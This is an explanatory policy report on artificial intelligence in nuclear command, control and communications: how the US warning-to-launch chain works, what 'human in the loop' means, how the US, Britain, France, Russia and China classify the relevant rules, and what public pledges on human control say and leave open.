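# Public disclosure versus classification of rules for AI use in nuclear command and control

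## Nuclear command and control and the rules that govern automation in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, inform the leader, carry and authenticate orders, and direct nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and several of the nine nuclear-armed states are now considering artificial intelligence for more of it. Governments have begun to promise publicly that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Engineers and missile crews need detailed instructions to carry out that promise, and states keep most of those instructions secret. Some of this secrecy protects the weapons, but secrecy also makes the promise hard for outsiders to judge.

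Outsiders know the American system best. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, rates the United States as the most open on this topic of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. But she finds that most information about the five powers' NC3 remains classified, and that outsiders can understand these systems only approximately.

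### From the sensor to the crew

Some estimates put American NC3 at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. People often confuse NC3 with command and control. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, defines command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and NC3 as the means by which that authority reaches the forces. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, gives the clearest public account of the sequence by following those means through an imagined Russian first strike.

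Infrared satellites give the first warning by detecting the heat of a rocket plume. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then track the missiles. American practice calls for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one cannot be mistaken for an attack. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Hays notes that the term appears in no unclassified government document, although a public Pentagon handbook describes the idea.

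Next, a network centred on Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado merges the readings, and officers judge whether they amount to an attack. If the evidence holds up, more senior people join through a series of scripted conference calls. Participants weigh the warning data in an early call, the president and the main advisers join for a missile attack conference, and participants in a final call oversee the sending of any order. All of this may have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, and within only a few minutes for a missile from a nearby submarine.

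Most planning for nuclear strikes happens long before a crisis. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, keeps a library of prepared strike options and can adapt them as a crisis unfolds. Only the president may choose among them. Richard Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, endorsed this principle in 2025 in his written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase of plans and communications equipment. To give an order, the president first proves his identity with codes from a card he carries.

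The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted text, and sends it by several routes at once. These include satellite links and very-low-frequency radio from aircraft, which a submerged submarine can receive. Crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm it and act on it, and no single person holds enough information to complete the critical steps alone. Most American weapons also carry a permissive action link, an electronic lock that keeps the weapon from arming without the right code. A commander can recall a bomber after take-off, but nobody can recall a missile after launch.

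British prime ministers write letters to the captains of missile submarines with instructions in case all communication is lost; Hays finds no public evidence of an American equivalent. Countries also define NC3 differently. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition includes planning and decision-making. Two governments could therefore accept the same sentence about AI in NC3 but understand it to cover different things.

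### Always and never

Everything in this chain has to meet two demands. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, which specialists call positive control, and they must never work otherwise, which is negative control. The Pentagon's statement of purpose for NC3, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), covers both demands: to enable authorised use and its termination, and to prevent accidents, theft and unauthorised access.

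The two demands conflict. Cortino and Murphy explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that deterrence depends on a credible guarantee that the forces can strike under any circumstances, including after an attack on the capital. This favours speed, backup routes for the order, and few points at which a missing code or a dead officer could stop it. Preventing a mistaken or unauthorised launch favours more locks and more people who have to agree. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, members of President Kennedy's inner circle felt at times that they were losing control of the forces. The United States afterwards tightened its controls and fitted more weapons with permissive action links. Hays describes these locks as friction that their designers added deliberately to slow the process down.

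Automation can help a valid order get through by rerouting it around a jammed transmitter, and can help block a false order by detecting a forged message. But improving one of these functions can weaken the other. For example, faster processing can remove the pause in which a duty officer would have noticed that something was wrong.

### Three kinds of automation

Fixed automation follows rules that a programmer wrote. The American SAGE air-defence network used large computers to process radar data in the 1950s, and Cold War planners used rule-based programs for missile targeting and guidance and for the logistics of launch orders. Such programs work well on inputs their designers foresaw and badly on others. Their great advantage for anyone supervising them is that an engineer can in principle trace the path from input to output.

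A machine learning system adjusts a vast set of numbers, called parameters, until they fit a body of examples. These parameters replace written rules, and Lin (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that a person who looks at them generally cannot work out what the rules are. Generative models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are machine learning systems that produce new text, images or plans. Saltini warns that they can produce false statements with full confidence.

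Rules for fixed programs and learned models have to be drafted differently. A rule for a fixed program can name the threshold at which an alarm sounds, and an inspector can look for that threshold in the code. A learned model has no such line of code, so the rule has to govern the training data, the tests the model must pass, the tasks it may perform and the person who reviews its output. With a generative model, even the range of possible outputs is open, so the rule has to rely mostly on limits on its use. A public rule about "automation" or "AI" that does not specify which kind of system it covers therefore leaves out important information.

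Two false alarms show how warning systems can fail. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic Soviet attack. In 1983, the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported an American missile launch that had not happened. Lin argues that an AI that merged all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack, because a good training tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. Only someone who could check information other than the sensor data could have found the mistake. Su and colleagues add that there have been very few nuclear crises for a model to learn from. Hays, by contrast, thinks that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, giving leaders more time to confer. Lin and Hays can both be right, because Hays has noisy or ambiguous readings in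 mind, while the 1979 data were clear but false.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public promises about AI and nuclear weapons often describe human control in terms of a loop. A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Launch from an American silo fits this definition because the crew must validate the order and act on it before the missile can launch.

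A human is *on* the loop when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. An example would be communications software that moves nuclear message traffic away from a damaged link on its own, while an operator watches and can cancel the change. Hays puts such rerouting in his middle category of risk because it could accidentally cut a key decision-maker out of the conversation.

*Out* of the loop means that the system acts with no one in a position to approve or stop it. The frightening version is a computer that launches missiles by itself. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer make that decision, and in every known arrangement the leader's order passes down a chain of people. More modest versions have existed for decades, such as the Cold War early-warning radars that used automatic signal processing to separate possible missiles from clutter. Operators could not do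 this unaided, and no one approved each echo the radars discarded.

The same NC3 system can have people in the loop at one step and out of it at another, so "human in the loop" means little unless the step is specified. Lin describes a hypothetical chain that is automated from the satellite to the confident recommendation a leader receives. A human still decides, so the system counts as having a human in the loop, but that person knows only what the machine has supplied. People also tend to defer to computers even when they have other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Lin also finds it unclear whether official promises to keep humans in the loop cover the assessment of warning data. Su and colleagues find that states have no shared definition of "human control", which one state may take to mean in the loop and another on the loop.

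### Where a rule can sit

A rule about automation can exist at any of seven levels, from a promise between presidents to a checklist in a launch control centre. The upper levels contain declaratory policy, which is what a state says publicly about how it will control or use its nuclear weapons. Implementing rules are further down, and are the detailed instructions, standards and procedures that put a general policy into effect. The American examples below come mostly from Hays's text and footnotes.

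| Layer | American example | Usually public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty or political pledge | The joint affirmation of human control by Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Yes |
| Statute | Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, on AI and nuclear safeguards | Yes |
| Presidential directive | A 1962 memorandum on electronic locks for nuclear weapons in NATO | Seldom when new; the 1962 text came out later, with cuts |
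| Departmental directive | Pentagon instruction on nuclear weapon surety (2024); instructions on certifying NC3 systems | Mixed: the first is public, the second classified |
| Command instruction | Joint Chiefs' instructions on certifying NC3 systems | Seldom for nuclear matters |
| Technical standard | Design details of modern permissive action links | Seldom |
| Crew procedure | Steps for checking and carrying out a launch order | In outline only |

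The top row lists pledges rather than a treaty because there is no binding international agreement on AI in nuclear decision-making. The certification entry refers to the Pentagon's formal process for checking that a system will do exactly what it should within the nuclear chain, even under attack. If the United States has a rule on how much testing a machine-learning model needs before its output may count towards a warning of attack, the certification instructions would be a natural place for it, but they are classified.

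Rules for AI in nuclear command and control become more specific at lower levels. At a summit, leaders can simply promise that a human decides. In Section 1638, Congress went further and listed things that AI should not compromise, including the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. Lower-level rules still have to settle whether a model may discard sensor readings before an officer sees them, and what the officer does when the model and the radar disagree. These rules are usually not published.

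The boundary between public and secret does not match the layers exactly, and it changes over time. The Pentagon describes the two-person rule, a crew procedure, in a public handbook. Earlier editions of that handbook gave more detail than the current one on how launch orders travel and what controls apply to them.

### What is known about AI in NC3

In mid-2025 Lin wrote that the public does not know how any particular state uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command and control, and that is still largely true. Experts can name the areas in which states use AI or are considering it, but they can seldom say which system is in service and what it does. Su and colleagues list three areas: strategic warning, targeting, and decision support. Decision-support software gathers, sorts or assesses information, or proposes options, for a person who decides.

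Statements about American intentions are hard to reconcile. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators of opportunities to move towards "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), a passage that Hays quotes. In September 2025 Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state meant to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to bring AI into the critical decision points of NC3. The three statements are consistent only if the words "directly" and "critical" are given a lot of weight.

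In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on AI for the cybersecurity of NC3 continued. Correll, by then the head of STRATCOM, told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and also integrating AI and autonomous systems, as reported by Salem in *STRATCOM*. It is unclear from his remark how far AI and autonomous systems are being integrated into NC3 itself.

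Much of AI's influence on nuclear decisions may come from systems outside NC3, which rules limited to formal NC3 systems would not cover. Shanahan regards the spread of AI into neighbouring systems, such as conventional surveillance and intelligence analysis, as almost certain, and he worries that leaders in a crisis may not know that a model shaped the information they receive. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Hays sees a similar problem with new satellite networks, which may feed data into nuclear warning without the certification that older satellites had to pass.

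Governments publish the least about the layers that would settle these matters. A description that reassures a rival that no weapon will fire by mistake might also help that rival stop one from firing at all, which leaves open which layers a state could show to outsiders and at what risk.

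## How states decide what is secret

American officials classify individual pieces of information, so a single document can contain both public and secret ones. The first sentence of a rule about AI in NC3 can be public even if a number in the next line is Top Secret. Much of the procedure for deciding what to classify is public, which makes the United States the easiest place to see how a state makes that decision.

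### The damage test

Most American classification rests on *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed that December. The order is available from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, cited it as the governing text in August 2026, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

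Four conditions must hold before an official can classify new information. First, the official must have the authority, which belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and the people to whom they delegate it in writing. Second, the government must own, produce or control the information. Third, the information must fall into one of eight categories. The most relevant to nuclear command are military plans and weapons systems, cryptology, the capabilities or vulnerabilities of systems, and the use of weapons of mass destruction. Fourth, the official must judge that unauthorised release could reasonably be expected to damage national defence or foreign relations, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

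This damage test also sets the classification level. Information is Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order has no scale for distinguishing serious from exceptionally grave damage, so two careful officials could classify the same fact at different levels. An official in significant doubt is supposed to leave the information unclassified or choose the lower level, but outsiders cannot enforce this rule in court. The order also forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, or to prevent embarrassment.

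Officials applying the test consider only the harm that release might do, not benefits such as calming a rival or helping a legislator find a mistake in a rule. A provision for exceptional cases lets a senior official consider those benefits later and decide, entirely at their own discretion, whether the public interest outweighs the damage.

Most people who mark documents copy the marking from an earlier document or look it up in a classification guide, rather than applying the damage test themselves. A guide breaks a subject into elements and gives a level and a duration for each. For example, an engineer who writes a test plan for NC3 software might look up "time allowed for message delivery" and copy the level from that row. What the public can learn about an AI rule therefore depends a good deal on how the guide divides the subject. If a single row covers all rules on software in NC3,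 the general principle gets the same level as the most sensitive threshold. Agencies must review their guides periodically and publish an unclassified version of the results.

Classification is meant to be temporary, so the classifier sets an end date, normally within ten years and at most 25 years away. Officials can also downgrade information to a lower level or declassify it altogether. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency head exempts them. Agency heads can exempt information that would, for example, help someone use weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codes, reveal war plans still in force or expose current vulnerabilities. A rule for an NC3 system still in service would probably meet at least one of these criteria. Exemptions can last 50 years and sometimes 75 or more.

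Members of the public can ask for an earlier review, and can appeal a refusal to a panel of senior officials whose decisions only the president can overturn. The panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, according to ISOO, more than half of them filed because an agency had missed its deadline to answer. Thomas's new procedures let the panel settle several appeals with one ruling, and its staff will check that agencies have written such rulings into their guides.

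### Nuclear secrets under a separate law

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 overrides the executive order wherever the two overlap. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and other special nuclear material, and the use of such material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody writes it down, without an official having to classify it. It stays secret until the government acts to release it.

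Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. The Departments of Energy and Defense create it by jointly moving information out of the Restricted Data category when they judge that it mainly concerns the military use of weapons and that ordinary defence secrecy can protect it. Both departments must agree before anyone declassifies it. The size of the nuclear stockpile was in this category until the government announced a total of 5,113 warheads in 2010. Neither category is subject to the automatic 25-year deadline for declassification or to the appeals panel's authority.

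Rules for software that relays a launch order would mostly come under the executive order on classification. An instruction on how that software interacts with the electronic lock inside a warhead might contain Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, and would then be much harder to release.

A third set of restrictions applies to Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information, or NC2-ESI. Officials add this handling category to a classification level, and a person cleared for Top Secret still needs separate approval to see the material. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set the policy in an instruction, and each armed service issues rules to carry it out. The U.S. Navy's *Safeguarding Nuclear Command and Control Extremely Sensitive Information* (2023) is 11 pages long and applies to everyone in the Navy who holds, uses or processes such material. It also covers older papers marked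 SIOP-ESI, after the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the Cold War name for the American nuclear war plan. The 2016 edition dropped directions that its parent documents already contained, so it did not give the full rules on its own. Outsiders can therefore learn who in the Navy has to protect these papers, but almost nothing about what is in them. A detailed rule on who or what may compose an emergency action message would be an obvious candidate for the category.

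### Four ways for a rule to be missing

An outsider who cannot find a rule on AI in NC3 could be in any of four situations, and each calls for a different next step.

The rule for AI use in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) may be classified. The Department of Defense directive *The Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication Enterprise* (2023) would be a likely place for it, but the directive's entry on the Pentagon's website gives only the title, the date, the responsible office and a note that authorised users can find the text on a classified network. The department's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) System* (2015), last changed in December 2022, has a similar entry. From these entries, outsiders at least know which documents to ask for. Some information about NC3 at this level is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction,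 Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007) sets out openly which offices manage the NC3 system and what each is responsible for.

An agency may also withhold a rule from the public without classifying it. This happened to the American military's main doctrine on nuclear operations. The Joint Chiefs posted it online in June 2019 and moved it to a restricted site within days. The Federation of American Scientists had already saved a copy.

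A published text may also have a classified annex. Readers then know that something is missing, but not whether the annex fills in details or makes exceptions. The Senate Armed Services Committee attached such an annex to the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, and a 2026 US presidential memorandum on AI also has one. Documents that result from an annex can also be secret. The committee used its annex to order an evaluation, which appeared in December 2025 as the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025). Its public entry gives a report number but no subject, and no redacted version is available.

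Finally, the government may not acknowledge that the rule exists. The executive order allows an agency to refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists when its existence is itself classified. The only clear examples are historical. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Historians had long suspected this, but the first documents to confirm it came out in the 1990s. Until then, citizens could not have learned from public statements on presidential control of nuclear weapons that there were exceptions.

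### What Strategic Command released

Two STRATCOM instructions show what officials release and what they withhold in practice. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained both under the Freedom of Information Act, and its director, Peter Hayes, has published a commentary on each.

U.S. Strategic Command's *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (SI 526-01), dated June 2020, sets out how the armed services should test nuclear weapons and the links that carry launch orders. Most of the text is still classified, according to its Nautilus catalogue entry (U.S. Strategic Command, 2025). The abstract of Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) mistakenly describes it as an instruction on missile warning, which is the title of a different document.

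STRATCOM did release the purpose of the instruction, its definitions and the formula that planners use to estimate whether a weapon will reach its target. The formula multiplies four probabilities:

probability of arrival = survival before launch × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − probability of hitting terrain on the way)

Planners then multiply the result by the probability that an arriving weapon does the intended damage. The instruction defines a separate figure for command and control, the probability that a crew receives a valid order and does everything needed to commit the weapon in time. This figure does not appear in the formula. In Hayes's hypothetical example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and carries out a valid order 85% of the time. The combined probability is 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%, but the planners' formula would still use 90%.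 He thinks this could give commanders too much confidence.

STRATCOM withheld the numbers needed to check whether he is right: the required number of tests, the statistical confidence they must reach, the size of the decline in performance that should cause concern, and the actual reliability of the command links. The released text does include a colour scale for how reliably a launch-control aircraft can reach missile silos by radio, in which 99% is green and anything below 96% is red. STRATCOM may have left the scale in because it shows what counts as good without showing how good the links are.

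STRATCOM also withheld some unclassified passages, explaining in its covering letter that together they would reveal classified relationships. People call this reasoning the mosaic theory. The executive order similarly lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something new that meets the damage test. Outsiders cannot easily challenge such a claim, because they would need the withheld passages to judge it.

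Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) runs to 120 pages, follows SI 526-01 and has no restrictions on release. This makes the boundary between secret and public rules look less orderly, because a subordinate command has published its testing rules in full while most of the instruction they follow is secret.

Hayes (2026) reports in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* that STRATCOM released a redacted version of its 111-page instruction on missile warning, SI 534-16, in 2018. (A NUDET is a nuclear detonation.) The instruction dates from 2011 and may since have been replaced. The released parts are surprisingly detailed about what people must do. They include the words an operator must use to report a launch by voice, and a rule that an operator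 at a regional warning site must take two separate actions to send a missile report in peacetime, to prevent accidental reports. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to a single action. STRATCOM thus let the public see that a commander can relax this safeguard when mistakes are most dangerous, which is important to anyone interested in human control of automated systems.

Under the instruction's policy on false alarms, warning of an attack on North America has to be unambiguous, but commanders in regions within range of shorter-range missiles accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The released text also uses the term "dual phenomenology", which Hays wrote appears in no unclassified government document. Hays may still be right, because the instruction is a partly classified document with unclassified passages.

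STRATCOM redacted the ten measures it uses to judge regional warning, the locations of some relay stations, and the arrangements for a complete failure of both main processing sites. Hayes names one of the redacted locations. Officially, information stays classified even if it leaks or an outsider works it out.

Neither instruction contains rules for AI. Hayes argues that the testing framework in SI 526-01 would need new measures for AI, such as how often a model raises a false alarm and how well it performs on deliberately misleading inputs. He acknowledges that STRATCOM may have revised the instruction since 2020. If it has, the earlier release suggests that the public could learn which measures STRATCOM uses without learning the score a model must reach.

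### An unclassified doctrine that nobody can read

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the process American forces use to decide what to strike. Bloomberg News obtained the text and described it in a report carried by NDTV. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. The only public version is from 2018, two revisions ago.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as "human in the loop", because a human initiates each action. It then anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which amounts to a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The same doctrine cautions against relying too much on AI output, and holds commanders responsible for priorities, timing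 and effects whatever tools they use. It says clear ethical guidelines are necessary but does not supply them.

When Bloomberg asked about the text, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The official spoke about the present and the chapter is about the future, so both statements can be true. But without the leak, the public would have had only the official's reassurance. Bloomberg's report does not connect the new chapter to nuclear weapons, for which the military has separate doctrine, so reading the passage as a plan for nuclear launch would be a mistake. The chapter matters for NC3 mainly because conventional targeting systems may affect the information that nuclear commanders receive.

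Classification is a poor guide to what people can read, as a comparison of this doctrine with SI 526-01 shows. Anyone can download the released part of SI 526-01, although most of the document is classified. The targeting doctrine is entirely unclassified, yet officially nobody outside can read the current version. An official who classifies a rule must identify the damage that its release would cause, but nobody had to do this for the doctrine because the Pentagon did not classify it.

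A request under the Freedom of Information Act might still make the doctrine public, as requests did for some earlier editions. Because the doctrine is unclassified, the Pentagon could not withhold it as classified information and would have to find another exemption in the act. Since the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, agencies cannot use the exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold other kinds of internal guidance. The Pentagon could also classify parts of the doctrine after receiving the request. The executive order on classification permits this for information that the government has never officially disclosed, but only document by document and under the direction of a senior official.

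### Britain, France, Russia and China

The other four nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises all have formal levels of secrecy. Their laws and publications show what officials may withhold, but contain little about how officials handle an actual rule on AI.

Britain classifies information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Its Freedom of Information Act of 2000 has exemptions for defence and national security, but officials normally have to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy before using them. American classifiers do not have to do this. Even so, Britain is not obviously more open about nuclear matters. Its governments are deliberately vague about when and how they would use nuclear weapons, and in 2021 the government stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile and for deployed warheads and missiles. Only the prime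 minister knows what is in the letters to submarine captains.

France has had two classification levels since 2021, Secret and Très Secret. Presidents explain nuclear policy mostly in speeches, such as Emmanuel Macron's at the École de Guerre in February 2020. The published defence code gives the order to engage the nuclear forces to the president and makes the chief of the defence staff responsible for having it carried out. The procedures between the order and its execution are secret. French defence archives normally open after 50 years, but a 2021 law keeps documents on the organisation, operation and protection of the nuclear deterrent closed until they lose their operational value, however long that takes.

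Russia also classifies information at three levels, under a 1993 law on state secrets. It has changed its practice on nuclear policy more visibly than the others. In February 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev approved two documents on the same day. The Kremlin published a general military doctrine, which included a sentence on when Russia might use nuclear weapons. It also announced a policy on nuclear deterrence but did not release the text. Outsiders could therefore read a broad condition for nuclear use but only guess what the more specific document added.

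In June 2020 President Vladimir Putin published its successor. It listed circumstances that might lead to nuclear use, including reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies, and an attack on sites whose loss would disrupt a Russian nuclear response. It also stated that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Putin replaced it with another published version, which lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional attack from a threat to the existence of the state to a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The new version also added mass launches of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones across the border to the listed circumstances.

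Russia published these policies at times of high tension with the West, so a state may publish nuclear policy to frighten its rivals as well as to reassure them. The published texts also cover only high-level policy. Neither mentions AI or explains how officers decide that data on a launch are reliable. A rule on machine assessment of warnings would matter most in that decision.

China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, also has three levels, with normal maximum terms of 10, 20 and 30 years. The revision also obliges officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if they got out. These roughly correspond to the American category of unclassified but unpublished documents, although they have an explicit basis in law. The Central Military Commission, which directs the armed forces, sets separate rules for military secrets. China has promised since its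 first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. It repeats this promise in public policy papers but does not publish the size of its arsenal or its procedures for carrying out the promise.

### An invented rule, taken apart

Suppose a government adopts the rule "no AI system may originate or transmit a launch order". The rule and the details below are invented. Officials would have to write at least six parts to put it into practice, and the American damage test gives a different result for each. The last column is a judgement about what a reasonable classification official might decide.

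| Part | Invented text | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | No AI system may originate or transmit a launch order. | Unclassified |
| Covered functions | The ban applies to composing, encrypting, authenticating and relaying the order. A list names the systems involved. | Functions unclassified, list of systems Secret |
| Procedure | Two officers prepare the order and check it by separate means before sending it. | Outline unclassified, exact steps Top Secret and perhaps NC2-ESI |
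| Numerical thresholds | If the two checks do not agree within 40 seconds, a third officer repeats them. | Secret |
| Fallback when communications fail | If no staffed ground station responds, an aircraft crew relays the order. | Top Secret |
| Suppliers | Two named companies maintain the message software and may not add AI models to it. | Names mostly unclassified, names matched to systems perhaps Secret |

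Any damage from publishing the principle would be hard to describe. Comparable American principles are already public. A published safety rule from the U.S. Air Force (2024) forbids using a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order, even in an emergency. A public Department of Defense instruction makes the president the sole authority for using nuclear weapons.

The principle's meaning depends on which functions it covers. Without exposing a particular system, a government could explain in general terms whether software "transmits" an order if it only chooses which radio link to use. But a list of named systems would show an attacker which links depend on people and which might respond badly to misleading data. An official could easily describe the damage from releasing such a list under the category of system vulnerabilities.

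The outline of the procedure is probably safe to publish. The Pentagon already describes the two-person rule in public, and STRATCOM released its two-action rule for missile reports. But publishing the exact steps, message formats and codes could help someone forge an order or get officers to reject a real one, and either could reasonably count as exceptionally grave damage.

The case for classifying a threshold depends on what it measures. An attacker who knew the 40-second limit would know roughly how long to interfere with the checks, so officials would have good reason to keep it secret. A minimum number of test runs for the software would be much less useful to an attacker. But officials might not treat that number as harmless, since STRATCOM withheld that sort of figure from SI 526-01 while releasing the colour scale for radio links.

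The suppliers' names may already be public through contracts or the companies' own announcements. NDTV reports, for example, that Anthropic provides AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks. An attacker would want to know which company's software, in which version, is used at which place in the chain, since that shows which company to infiltrate. Officials could classify the combination of these facts under the compilation provision even if each one were public.

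The fallback is the hardest part. Publishing it would show an enemy which stations and aircraft to destroy first, and STRATCOM removed this kind of information from SI 534-16. But the fallback is also where an exception to the principle is most likely. If an automated relay could pass on the order once every staffed station had gone silent, the published ban would be false in the war it was written for. The government could also publish a sentence stating that the ban has no exception for a communications failure. A cautious classification official might object even to that, because an enemy could conclude that killing the crews would stop the order.

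## What the published rules say and what they leave open

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes statements by India, Pakistan and the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises. It has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Some of the statements cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warning before it or the order after it. None of them is a treaty, and only one is part of a statute. Their main terms have no agreed definitions, so each government can largely decide what it has promised.

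### Washington, London and Paris

In 2021 the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the act of authorizing use, and the governments that took up the idea worded it differently.

Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in its AI strategy of June 2022 to keep "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". Political control here means control by elected leaders. The government returned to the idea in its 2025 defence review (reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs*, 2026), stating that only the prime minister can authorise the use of British nuclear weapons. Both are policy statements, which a later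 government could replace without passing a law.

In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) promised "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They described this as long-standing policy. They wrote the paper for that summer's NPT Review Conference, a periodic meeting of the treaty's members, and listed the promise among measures that the conference might endorse. The conference ended without a consensus document, so the promise remained a statement by the three governments.

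This wording has since spread. In 2024, a summit in South Korea on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, produced a non-binding Blueprint for Action with almost the same words. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. Saltini notes that similar language appeared in the original February 2023 version of an American political declaration on military AI. The version that other governments joined that November omitted it.

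The American formula differs slightly. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, published in October 2022, the Biden administration said it would in all cases keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." to begin or end nuclear use. The review's sentence does not mention AI. It ends a paragraph on how the United States prevents accidental and unauthorised launches.

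A posture review is executive policy that a new administration can replace, but the Trump administration has not replaced the 2022 review. According to the Arms Control Association's *Digests and Blog* (2026), the Pentagon chose to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead. The administration restated the 2022 promise in its national report to the NPT Review Conference that opened on 27 April 2026. There it promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the earlier policy, although the new wording omits "all actions critical to".

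France also prepared a national report for the 2026 conference. According to the factsheet, the report refers to the 2022 commitment under the heading of control over nuclear weapons. France's *Report Submitted by France in the Context of Actions 5, 20 and 21 of the Final Document* (March 2025) describes the decision on nuclear use as reserved for the president. The president also sets the operational status of the nuclear forces, and strict legal procedures support this political control. A national report describes how a state carries out its existing obligations and does not create new ones.

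### Two American texts from late 2024

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The affirmation appeared in official accounts of the meeting, but neither leader signed an agreement. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with the statement.

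Five weeks after Lima, the annual U.S. defence authorisation act became law with a section on AI and nuclear deterrence (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). In the first half of the section, Congress expressed its opinion that AI could help secure strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how weapons in the stockpile work. In the second half, it declared that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether by affecting how weapons systems function, by affecting how crews validate messages from their commanders, or by undermining "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

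Congress would have to pass another law to repeal Section 1638, whereas a president can remove a sentence from a posture review without Congress. The section is otherwise weak. Its title describes it as a "Sense of Congress", its main verb is "should", and it doesn't limit spending or require reports. An official who ignored it would be acting against declared policy but would face no penalty under the section.

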